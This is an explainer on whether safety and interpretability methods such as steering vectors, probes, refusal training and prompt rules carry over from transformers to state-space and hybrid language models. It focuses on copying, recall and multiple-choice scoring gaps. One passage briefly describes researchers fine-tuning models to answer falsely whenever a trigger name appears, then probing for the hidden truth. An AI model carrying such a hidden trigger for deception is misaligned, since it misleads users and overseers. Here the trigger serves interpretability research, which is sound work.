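# Capability gaps mistaken for failures of alignment methods on new architectures

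## Testing whether a safety method carries over to a new architecture

Researchers developed most methods for making language models safer, and for inspecting what happens inside them, on transformers. The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all recent large language models. Its central component is attention, which lets the model look back at any earlier word in the text. Newer designs replace some or all attention with a running memory of fixed size. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model has to find out whether the older safety methods still work on it, usually by applying a method to both kinds of model and comparing the scores.

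A low score on the newer model is hard to interpret because the safety method may have failed or the model may have been unable to do the test. Models with a fixed-size memory tend to be worse at copying text from earlier in the prompt and at looking up facts that appeared there. Some safety tests require these skills even though they aren't designed to measure them.

### Attention, recurrent state and hybrids

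A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In the notation of *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), a paper on memory in recurrent models, the output at position *t* is

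$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^{\top} k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}\, v_i$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The layer keeps every key and value in a cache, so a name on the first page remains available for lookup on the fiftieth. The price is that the cache grows with the text, and the work of processing a whole text grows with the square of its length.

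A state-space model (SSM) works differently. It carries the past in a state of fixed size and updates that state token by token. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* defines the model by two equations. The first updates the state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

The second computes the layer's output from the updated state:

$$y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the current token, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ controls what it writes into the state, and $C_t$ controls what it reads out. Suppose the state were a single number, and at each step the layer kept 90 per cent of it and added the new input. Starting from zero, inputs of 5 and then 3 would leave a state of 7.5. Inputs of 0 and then 7.5 would leave the same state, so nobody could tell from the state alone which pair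 came in. Real states hold far more than one number, but their size still does not grow with the length of the text.

Mamba is the best-known family of SSMs. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao described the problem as one of compression. Attention "explicitly does not compress context at all", while a recurrent model can only be as good as its compressed state. They let $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token, so that the model can store relevant information and skip filler. The state still stays the same size however long the text is. *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on running these models efficiently, gives its dimension in the first Mamba as 16.

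The term "recurrent model" covers any language model with a fixed-size state, including SSMs and the separate RWKV family. Some newer recurrent layers, such as Gated DeltaNet, store values under keys. Before adding a new input, these layers correct what the state already holds under the same key, whereas Mamba adds each new input directly to the state.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Olmo Hybrid* that, after about 32,000 tokens, one layer has to store 512 MiB with full multi-head attention, 128 MiB with a common memory-saving variant, and 1.05 MiB with their Gated DeltaNet. The smaller memory makes copying and recall worse, and Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) argued in *Repeat After Me* that this is why transformers are better at copying.

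Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes the usual arrangement, in which most layers carry a fixed-size state and a smaller number keep attention so the model can still look up individual tokens directly.

### Four methods that people want to transfer

A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to make a behaviour more or less likely. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) built steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers. One answer in each pair showed a behaviour, such as consenting to be modified, and the other showed its opposite. They averaged the activations for each of the two kinds of answer, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations, using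 a multiplier to set its strength and sign.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as truth or harmfulness. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob", then used probes to look for the correct answer inside those models. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

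**Refusal training** changes the model's weights by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Evaluators then count how many harmful requests the model still answers and how many harmless ones it now refuses.

**Written rules in a prompt** need no training and no access to activations. An operator opens the prompt with instructions, such as "never give out a customer's address", and expects the model to follow them for the rest of the conversation. This works only while the model can still retrieve the rule from what it has kept of the context.

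### What a transfer test compares

In a transfer test, researchers apply a method from one architecture to a model of another and compare the two models' scores. A useful comparison needs at least four scores, one for each model with the method and one for each without it. If the new model scores 20 points lower without the method, a lower score with the method is no evidence about the method.

Paulo and colleagues ran a fairly careful version of this test, comparing Mamba 2.8b, an SSM, with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size. Both models were trained on the same text, SlimPajama, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat dataset. They then tried to steer seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured how much the steering vector shifted the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. They computed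 a vector for each layer and reported the largest effect across layers, so that a poor choice of layer could not make steering look weaker than it was in either model.

For many of the behaviours, the response on Mamba was somewhat smaller. Both models were trained on the same text, so a difference in training data does not explain this. But the untreated models may still differ in how well they read a two-option question and pick a letter, so the smaller response has several possible explanations.

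### Three explanations for a poor score

One possibility is a **capability gap**, meaning that the two untreated models differ in a skill that the test or the method needs. Such a gap can come from training rather than architecture. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Super, a hybrid model, scored 33.5 at a length of one million tokens on RULER, a benchmark of long-context skills, after a stage of software-engineering training on shorter contexts. A short recovery stage brought the score back to 81.0 with no change to the architecture. A safety test with very long prompts could have given quite different results on those two checkpoints, though this is an inference, since NVIDIA ran the comparison for other reasons.

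An **implementation mismatch** means that researchers applied the method at the wrong place or strength for the new architecture. For example, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a direction estimated from a layer's fresh output controlled refusals, but one estimated from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, did not. The fresh output comes from attention in a transformer and from the recurrent block in their Mamba model. Copying settings from one model to another also failed. In recurrent models, researchers can also add a vector to the state itself, an option that transformers lack.

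The remaining explanation is **method failure**, where the method has little effect even though the researchers have applied it properly and the model has every skill that the method and the test need. Perhaps the method relied on something that attention layers do and recurrent layers don't. People tend to draw this conclusion from a low score, though it takes more work to establish than the other explanations.

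An invented case shows how the three can produce the same number. A law firm wants its assistant to respect confidentiality. Each test prompt contains a list of clients, some marked confidential, followed by ten pages of correspondence and a question about one client. The assistant should decline in the 50 prompts where that client is confidential and answer in the other 50. The firm has a steering vector that makes a model more likely to decline when a client is confidential.

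Without the vector, the transformer declines on 2 of the 50 confidential clients and answers on all 50 of the others, so it gets 52 out of 100 correct. With the vector, it declines on 42 of the confidential clients and answers on 46 of the others, which raises its score to 88. The firm then tries a new recurrent model, which scores 52 without the vector and 54 with it.

- *Capability gap.* The model can no longer retrieve which names the list marked. The vector does make it more cautious, but it declines more or less at random: on 27 of the confidential clients and 23 of the others. That leaves 27 correct refusals and 27 correct answers.
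- *Implementation mismatch.* The model remembers the list perfectly well. The firm copied the layer number and the strength from the transformer, and at that setting the vector hardly changes anything. The model declines on 4 confidential clients and answers on all 50 others. A different layer would have brought the score to 85.
- *Method failure.* The model remembers the list, and the firm has searched every layer and a wide range of strengths. The best result is still 4 refusals and 50 answers.

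The total is 54 in all three cases, but the sensible next step differs. With a capability gap, the firm has learned little about the vector and needs a test that the model can do. It also has a separate problem, because an assistant that loses track of the list is unsafe for this job with or without steering. With a mismatch, the firm needs a few days of tuning. It should look for another method only if the method itself has failed. In practice, a model may have both a recall gap and a badly placed vector.

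### Current models with recurrent layers

This worry is practical because recurrent layers appear beyond small research models. Merrill and colleagues list several hybrids from 2025, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, and the 2026 models are much larger.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Of those layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent despite its name, and 24 use a form of ordinary attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes the other 24 so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of everything before it.

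Alibaba's Qwen3.5 follows a similar plan. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.5*, describes a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. Qwen's model card for the 397-billion-parameter version lists three of these layers for every attention layer, or 45 out of 60. The 9-billion-parameter version has the same ratio. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention. The company's later Super model, the one with the long-context dip, was fine-tuned partly for safety, so developers are already training safety behaviour into hybrids.

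Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is probably the most convenient of these models for research. It has 7 billion parameters and can be compared with a very similar transformer, Olmo 3 7B, which had largely the same training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five more open hybrid models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for groups with little computing power.

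All of these are hybrids, so tests on pure Mamba or RWKV models provide only limited evidence about them. A hybrid still has some attention layers for exact lookup, and its recall may be no worse than a transformer's. On RULER, Merrill and colleagues measured 92.8 for Olmo Hybrid and 95.8 for Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, with the same context-extension technique used for both, the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9. The comparison slightly favors the hybrid, because its recurrent layers replaced the three quarters of Olmo 3's layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. Even so, a tester who assumed that the model with recurrent layers was weaker would have been wrong at 64,000 tokens.

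## Why a fixed-size memory limits copying and recall

A recurrent model can't recall everything in a long enough text, because its fixed-size state can hold only so much. But many of the recall failures that researchers have measured happened on texts that would have fitted easily into the state. For those failures, what the model learned in training probably matters at least as much as storage.

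### How many strings a state can tell apart

Jelassi and colleagues proved the storage limit for a simple memory test. A model reads a string of *L* tokens followed by a copy marker, then must write out the same string. The tester picks each token at random from an alphabet of *D* tokens, so there are $D^L$ possible strings, all equally likely.

Let *S* be the set of states that the model's memory can be in, and |*S*| the number of those states. The number is finite because a computer stores the state in a finite number of bits. Once the model has read the copy marker, all it has kept of the string is its current state. That state determines the first token it writes. The state and that token together determine the next state, which determines the second token, and so on to the end. (The proof assumes that the model always writes its most probable token.) Each state therefore leads to exactly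 one output. If two different strings leave the model in the same state, it writes the same thing for both and gets at least one of them wrong. So it can copy at most |*S*| of the $D^L$ strings, and its error rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

For example, a memory of two bits has four states, so a model with that memory can correctly copy at most four strings of a given length. With a two-letter alphabet, it gets at least half of the eight strings of length three wrong, and at least three quarters of the sixteen strings of length four. To copy every string of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ letters, a model needs $L \log_2 D$ bits of state, which grows in proportion to the length. The proof doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a bigger network with the same amount of state has the same limit.

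A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings, because it can look up its place in the original. Jelassi and colleagues showed how to construct one. The first layer labels each input token with the *n* tokens before it. The second layer finds the input token whose label matches the last *n* tokens written and outputs that token. Suppose each letter is a token, *n* is 2, the input is "treason" and the model has written "trea". The last two letters, "ea", occur once in the input and are followed by "s", so the model outputs "s".

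This procedure fails only if the same *n* tokens occur twice in the input. For random strings, the probability of a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. With 26 letters, a length of 300 and *n* = 5, this bound is about 0.8 per cent, and raising *n* to 6 divides it by 26. The transformer's width therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the length. The transformer still has to store the string itself, which it does in its cache.

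An example from Jelassi and colleagues can be used to estimate how long a text must be before the limit matters. Their example state is made of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the state has room for about 2,000 tokens if every bit is used perfectly, which is unrealistic for a trained model. Still, if a model with such a state can't copy 300 tokens, the reason is that it hasn't learned to use the state well, not that the state is too small.

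### Experiments on copying and lookup

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer training examples than Mamba on strings of up to 300 letters, and about 10 times fewer on strings of up to 30. A 300-letter string carries only about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits, so the difference was in learning rather than in memory capacity.

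Mamba also failed to copy strings longer than those it was trained on. All the models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and copied strings of those lengths perfectly. Beyond 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. The transformers' accuracy fell more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they encoded the order of tokens. One variant, which restricts some of its attention to the last few tokens, was still almost perfect at 1,000 tokens. A transformer with the widely used RoPE encoding did much worse, so using attention doesn't guarantee good copying at every length.

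The successful transformer seemed to use the lookup procedure from the proof. When the researchers planted repeated sequences in the input, its accuracy held up for repeats of four tokens or fewer and started to drop at five, as expected if the model finds its place using roughly the last five tokens.

In another experiment, the models had to find a short sequence in a string and output what came next. When the short sequence was given after the string, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 tokens lost little accuracy at 100 tokens, while Mamba did badly beyond its training length. When it was given first, Mamba was perfect even on the longer strings and beat two of the transformer variants. A model given the sequence first can discard everything else, so it needs very little memory. So the order of a prompt can create or remove a gap between the same two models. The law firm's confidentiality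 test described earlier has the less favourable order, with the list of clients at the start and the question at the end.

All of these models were small and had learned a single task. Jelassi and colleagues also compared general language models from two families, Pythia transformers and Mamba, at similar sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families had trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so it was the better language model by the usual measure.

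The smallest Pythia copied passages of ordinary text better than the largest Mamba, even though the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold the passages in principle. Both families did worse when the words were shuffled, and the largest Mamba scored zero on shuffled passages of 300 tokens. This fits the idea that a model with a fixed-size state does better on text it can compress.

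The phone-book test is closer to something a user might ask for. Each prompt contained a list of made-up names and phone numbers, two worked examples, and a question about one of the names. With 70 or more entries in the list, the 410-million-parameter Pythia was more accurate than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. On questions about short paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the largest Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs got longer. The SQuAD results are rough because they come from only 50 questions, but they are consistent with the phone-book results. Matching these models by perplexity would not have revealed the gap in recall.

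### Associative recall in ordinary text

People rarely ask a model to repeat a whole passage, but they often need it to find one thing in the context that goes with another, such as the number that belongs to a name. This is called associative recall, with the name as the key and the number as the value. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this skill contributes to the difference between architectures in predicting ordinary text.

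Researchers trained 17 models on the Pile and found that transformers beat three alternatives, H3, Hyena and RWKV, by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They then separated out the tokens that completed a pair of words seen earlier in the same text but rare in the training data. For example, if an article has mentioned "Tim Rice" once and now says "Tim" again, a model can look back to predict "Rice". These tokens made up only 6.4 per cent of the total but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average.

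Among models of about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 1.98 on the recall tokens and RWKV had 3.82. On all other tokens, RWKV did slightly better, with 10.51 against the transformer's 10.62. A transformer with 70 million parameters also beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion on the recall tokens.

To study the skill in isolation, Arora and colleagues designed a test called multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads random pairs, such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", then several keys, such as "C" and "A", and should output 6 and 4. The pairs change with every example, so a model can't memorise them in training. Two-layer transformers of width 64 solved the test at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. The alternatives reached 90 per cent accuracy only when their width was at least equal to the sequence length.

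These results don't carry over directly to Mamba, which the paper didn't test. Arora and colleagues attributed the gap to the fact that these alternatives combine tokens using filters that don't change with the input, whereas Mamba's updates do. The paper's remedy has held up better than its scores. Adding three attention layers to a model built from a simplified version of these designs lowered its perplexity on recall tokens to 1.95, slightly better than the transformer's. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, later traced the retrieval gap in larger models to a few heads, which would explain why a little attention helps so much.

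### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt. It often involves recall, because the model has to use the examples, but it doesn't always require storing each one exactly. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers and Mamba models with roughly equal numbers of parameters from scratch on a range of in-context learning tasks.

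In the linear regression task, the prompt lists points and the value of an unknown linear function at each, and the model has to predict the value at a new point. Mamba did as well as the transformer on this task and on a version where the function was a small neural network. In principle, a running summary of the examples is enough for linear regression, because the least-squares solution depends on a fixed number of sums, however many examples there are.

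Mamba outperformed transformers on two tasks. The first was sparse parity, where the answer is the product of two entries in a list of ten plus and minus ones, and the model must work out which two. A two-layer Mamba model solved it, while transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps. The second was regression with 90 per cent of the examples replaced by the same dummy pair, which Mamba learned to ignore more reliably than the transformer did. When the dummy examples varied, the transformer did better.

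Mamba did worse than transformers at learning decision trees, and it failed at a version of MQAR in which keys and values are random vectors. Its mean squared error on retrieving vectors of length one was above 0.1, while the error for transformers was close to zero. It also trailed on RegBench, a benchmark in which models infer the rules of an artificial language from samples. After 15 passes through the training data, its accuracy was 69.4 per cent, against 92.6 for a transformer in the benchmark's original paper. After 120 passes the scores were 87.8 and 98.9, so more training halved the gap. Two hybrids scored above 99 per cent after 15 passes.

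Other researchers have found that recurrent models can learn in context. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* that Mamba closely matched transformers on function fitting and natural-language tasks. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, Mamba needs about as many examples as a transformer to learn functions that depend on a single hidden direction in the input. A recurrent model can therefore do well on some tests that put examples in the prompt. It is more likely to fail when it has to reproduce a particular item from the prompt exactly.

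### Architecture or training

Researchers disagree about how much of the recall gap comes from the architecture itself. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, suspected that poor tuning explained part of the gap in earlier comparisons. They focused on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually try a few values and keep the best one, and Arora and colleagues had tried four.

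Okpekpe and Orvieto searched learning rates much more finely, with over 3,000 training runs. Transformers solved MQAR across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored close to zero at most rates and close to perfect within a narrow band, which the earlier search could miss. Within that band, it solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width.

The model's shape also affected how well it copied, even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Mamba models usually have twice as many layers as transformers with the same width and number of parameters. Jelassi and colleagues had used this arrangement for copying, with 24 layers of width 1,024. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a Mamba model of that shape copied with 16 per cent accuracy. A Mamba model with 12 wider layers and the same 150 million parameters reached 100 per cent, as did the transformer.

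Comparing single-layer models would have favoured Mamba, which scored 99 per cent on MQAR. Attention scored 2 per cent because the usual lookup procedure needs two layers of attention. Adding a short convolution, which blends each token with its neighbours, raised the single-layer attention model to 99 per cent.

Okpekpe and Orvieto concluded from these results that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how they train, not in what they can express. This is too strong as a general claim, because no learning rate gets around the counting bound, but it's reasonable for the tests they ran. Their hardest MQAR setting had 64 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which take at most 1,664 bits to store, or 52 numbers of 32 bits, so the models were far from the bound. They also tested each MQAR model at the length it had trained on, so better tuning may not prevent the collapse that Jelassi and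 colleagues saw on longer strings. Some gap also remained for other designs, such as Hyena at small widths.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one part of a recurrent layer at a time to find out which parts matter. Every model had a state of 1,024 numbers, and the hardest MQAR test had 32 pairs. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.518 without a short convolution and 0.983 with one. Adding the convolution to a version of Mamba-2 raised its score from 0.151 to 0.592. The convolution does not enlarge the recurrent state, so models with states of the same size can differ greatly in recall.

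This partly conflicts with Okpekpe and Orvieto, who removed the convolution from a well-tuned Mamba and lost only one percentage point. When Boesch and Wee tuned the learning rate, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution rose to 0.870, but Mamba-2 without it never got above 0.172. They used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trains less well than the official one, and their models had only about 29,000 parameters. Their paper is also a preliminary preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. So it's still unclear how much Mamba depends on the convolution.

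A second experiment in the same paper separates the effects of memory and training more cleanly. The model had to remember four pairs while it read a stretch of irrelevant tokens. Recurrent models that could handle 32 pairs in the first test did no better than guessing. Boesch and Wee then changed only the training, varying the distance between the pairs and the question. A model that had scored 0.021, about chance level, now scored 1.000, so it had enough memory for the task before the change. Success depended on the random starting point, with seven of ten runs solving the task under the new training and one of ten in the comparison group. At 512 tokens, lengthening the distance on a schedule failed in all six runs, but lengthening it only while accuracy held up worked in all six.

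### Recall in the designs of 2025 and 2026

The scores for Pythia, Hyena and the first Mamba are history by now. Newer layers such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention belong to a family called linear attention, which drops the exponential from the attention formula. Without it, the layer can add every key and value to one matrix of fixed size instead of keeping them all in a cache:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = M_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^{\top} k_i)\, v_i$$

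Here $M_t$ is the state, and *k*, *v*, *q* and *o* are the key, value, query and output as before. Suppose all keys have length one and the query equals the key of item *j*. The output is then $v_j$ plus a share of every other value, and each share is larger the more that value's key resembles $k_j$. These unwanted shares disappear only if the keys are at right angles to one another, and a *d*-dimensional space has room for only *d* such keys. With more than *d* items, the recalled values start to mix, long before the state runs out of bits. DeltaNet layers reduce this mixing with the correction step described earlier. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention also let old content fade.

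Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared four such designs with ordinary attention. They put each type of layer in an otherwise matched network of about 340 million parameters and trained all the networks on the same 15 billion tokens. Like Arora and colleagues, they looked separately at tokens that complete a rare pair from earlier in the text. The table shows, in nats, how much each design's prediction loss exceeded the transformer's. A difference of 0.1 nats means the transformer gave the correct token about 10 per cent more probability on average.

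| Design | Extra loss on recall tokens | Extra loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Linear Attention | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| DeltaNet | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.12 | −0.02 |

The newer designs still have a recall gap, though their other predictions are about as good as the transformer's. The gap grows with distance. For Kimi Delta Attention, it was 0.07 nats when the earlier pair was at most 511 tokens back and 0.33 nats when it was further back.

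Lindqvist and Orvieto also measured how much a state can hold when a model trains on MQAR directly. A single layer of linear attention retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state. Changing the number of parameters without changing the state size made little difference. Each pair carries about 24 bits, and 32 numbers of 32 bits each could hold 1,024 bits, so the practical limit is far below the one from the counting argument. It is still high for a language model. A layer with the state size used in their 340-million-parameter models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens.

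*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that the necessary state size grows with the number of pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto found the plainest form of linear attention to be one of the best recurrent designs, but in the other paper it remained poor at 16 pairs even with the best state size. Small synthetic tests seem quite sensitive to their setup.

A single layer can hold thousands of pairs, yet language models with many such layers recall less well than transformers. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspected that ordinary text contains too little recall to train these models well, since only 1.7 per cent of the tokens in their sample were recall tokens. For the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context, without changing the architecture or the amount of training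 data. Together, the two changes closed the long-distance recall gap with a transformer trained in the standard way, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

This is probably the best evidence that training causes much of the gap in current designs, because the researchers changed the training but not the architecture. Still, something about the recurrent design makes copying harder to learn, since the transformer learned it from standard training and the recurrent model didn't. The models were also small by current standards. Whether a commercial model with recurrent layers has this gap depends on its training data and how many attention layers it keeps, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

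The gap in recall can be hard to measure. Lindqvist and Orvieto took questions from the TriviaQA dataset and changed the answer in each accompanying document, so that a model had to rely on the document rather than on what it had learned in training. When prompted with the original question, the transformer gave the new answer in 16.4 per cent of cases and the Kimi Delta Attention model in 14.4 per cent. When the researchers instead prompted both models with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8 and 60.3 per cent, and the gap widened from 2 points to 13.5.

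## Why multiple-choice scores understate what state-space models know

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to know the right answer and find its letter in the prompt. Pure SSMs take longer than transformers to learn the second step, so they can score close to chance on subjects they know roughly as well as transformers do.

### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

The clearest example comes from NVIDIA's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), in which Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The models averaged 67.9, 68.1 and 68.6 per cent respectively on five benchmarks of common sense and school science. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the transformer scored 46.3 per cent, while the two state-space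 models scored 28.0 and 29.2 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Waleffe and colleagues then tried the MMLU questions in three formats. In the standard format, the prompt lists the options with the letters A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. A variant keeps the list but compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The cloze format leaves the options out of the prompt and also compares the probabilities of the answer texts. The table shows accuracy in per cent with five worked examples in the prompt.

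| Model | Letters, with list | Answer texts, with list | Answer texts, no list (cloze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3 | 46.6 | 39.2 |
| Mamba | 28.0 | 29.2 | 39.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 38.2 |

The gap disappears in the cloze format, so the SSMs had probably learned about as much as the transformer. But scoring the answer texts instead of the letters made little difference when the prompt still listed the answers. Compared with the cloze format, the list raised the transformer's score by about 7 points and lowered the SSMs' scores by 7 to 11. Waleffe and colleagues suspected that the SSMs couldn't route what they knew about each answer into a single letter. That doesn't fully explain why the list also lowered their scores when they didn't have to produce a letter. Keeping recall out of a multiple-choice test therefore requires removing the list as well as the letters.

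More training removed most of the gap. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7 per cent on standard MMLU and the transformer 50.1. Without worked examples, Mamba-2 was slightly ahead, at 47.3 against 45.7. The longer runs also used a larger batch size and a higher learning rate, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

On the phone-book test from Jelassi and colleagues, however, the transformer was almost perfect up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, while the SSMs started to make mistakes at around 500. Mamba-2 still did so after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. The wrong phone numbers often had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues called "fuzzy memory". Naming the person before the list helped, but the SSMs still made mistakes well before 4,096 tokens. An SSM can therefore catch up on MMLU but remain much worse at exact recall, so a good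 MMLU score doesn't show that it can find a rule or a name in a long prompt.

Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, using attention in only 4 of its 56 layers. It scored 53.6 per cent on MMLU and beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks. But it had trailed the transformer on MMLU until about 1.5 trillion tokens into training, so comparing early checkpoints of the two models could have made the hybrid look less knowledgeable than it was.

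A model can also lose points by answering in the wrong words. *Jamba* (2024), a report on an early hybrid, compares a pure Mamba model with an attention model, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. The two did about equally well on most benchmarks. But on IMDB, where the model has to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", Mamba scored 48.8 and the attention model 84.1. Mamba often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10". Some of these answers were reasonable judgements of the review, but they didn't count.

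A hybrid followed the format and scored 90.9. On a review that Mamba got wrong, one of the hybrid's attention heads focused on the labels of the worked examples in the prompt. The Jamba researchers conjectured that pure Mamba has trouble learning a format from examples because it lacks attention. They didn't test this directly, and their models were trained on far less text than NVIDIA's, so longer training might have fixed the problem.

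### How a model finds the letter

Bick and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when it answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose the prompt asks which planet is closest to the Sun, lists "A. Venus", "B. Mercury", "C. Mars" and "D. Earth" on separate lines, and ends with "Answer:". The model needs two kinds of attention head to find the letter. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

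A Gather Head works on each option separately. At the line break after "B. Mercury", for example, it collects information from the tokens on that line, including the letter. Each of the four line breaks then holds a condensed version of its option.

An Aggregate Head in a later layer compares the end of the prompt, just after "Answer:", with the four line breaks. It gives most of its weight to the line break for Mercury and copies the information stored there. The model can then output "B".

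A model's knowledge that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun is spread over many layers and is separate from its ability to find the answer in a list. In the cloze format, the evaluator only checks how probable "Mercury" is after the question, so the model needs to know the fact but doesn't have to find it in a list.

SSMs have no queries and keys in this sense, but their layers also combine information from earlier tokens. Substituting the SSM's state equation into itself, starting from an empty state, gives

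$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(C_t^{\top} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{i+1} B_i\right) x_i$$

The expression in brackets is the weight of token *i* in the output at position *t*, so researchers can plot it like an attention pattern. Bick and colleagues found gathering and aggregating in SSMs too, but with weights spread less sharply, so that SSM heads mixed in irrelevant text from the tokens around the correct line break.

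The formulas suggest why. In attention, the exponential magnifies differences between match scores, so a score that is 5 higher gives a weight about 148 times as large. The SSM formula has no such step, and the weights of two neighbouring tokens share almost all the same *A* factors. The weights can still differ through $B_i$, so an SSM can produce a sharp pattern, but less easily.

### Disabling individual heads

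To find the heads that matter, Bick and colleagues removed layers one after another from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. They tracked its MMLU score and its average on six benchmarks they called knowledge-focused tasks, which score full answer texts. The knowledge average declined steadily, while MMLU stayed about the same until they removed one particular layer and it collapsed.

They kept the network up to and including that layer, which left about 4 billion parameters. In the last two layers, they also disabled every head except one Gather Head and one Aggregate Head. This pruned model still scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Disabling either of the two heads lowered its MMLU score to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, while the knowledge score stayed at 39. The same experiment on two SSMs gave less abrupt results. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, so it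 learned by imitating that transformer. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the first version of Mamba. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Pruned model | Both kinds of head | No Gather Heads | No Aggregate Heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

The pruned Llama needed one Aggregate Head to keep 98 per cent of its MMLU score. Of the SSMs, Llamba needed two to keep 95 per cent, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 per cent.

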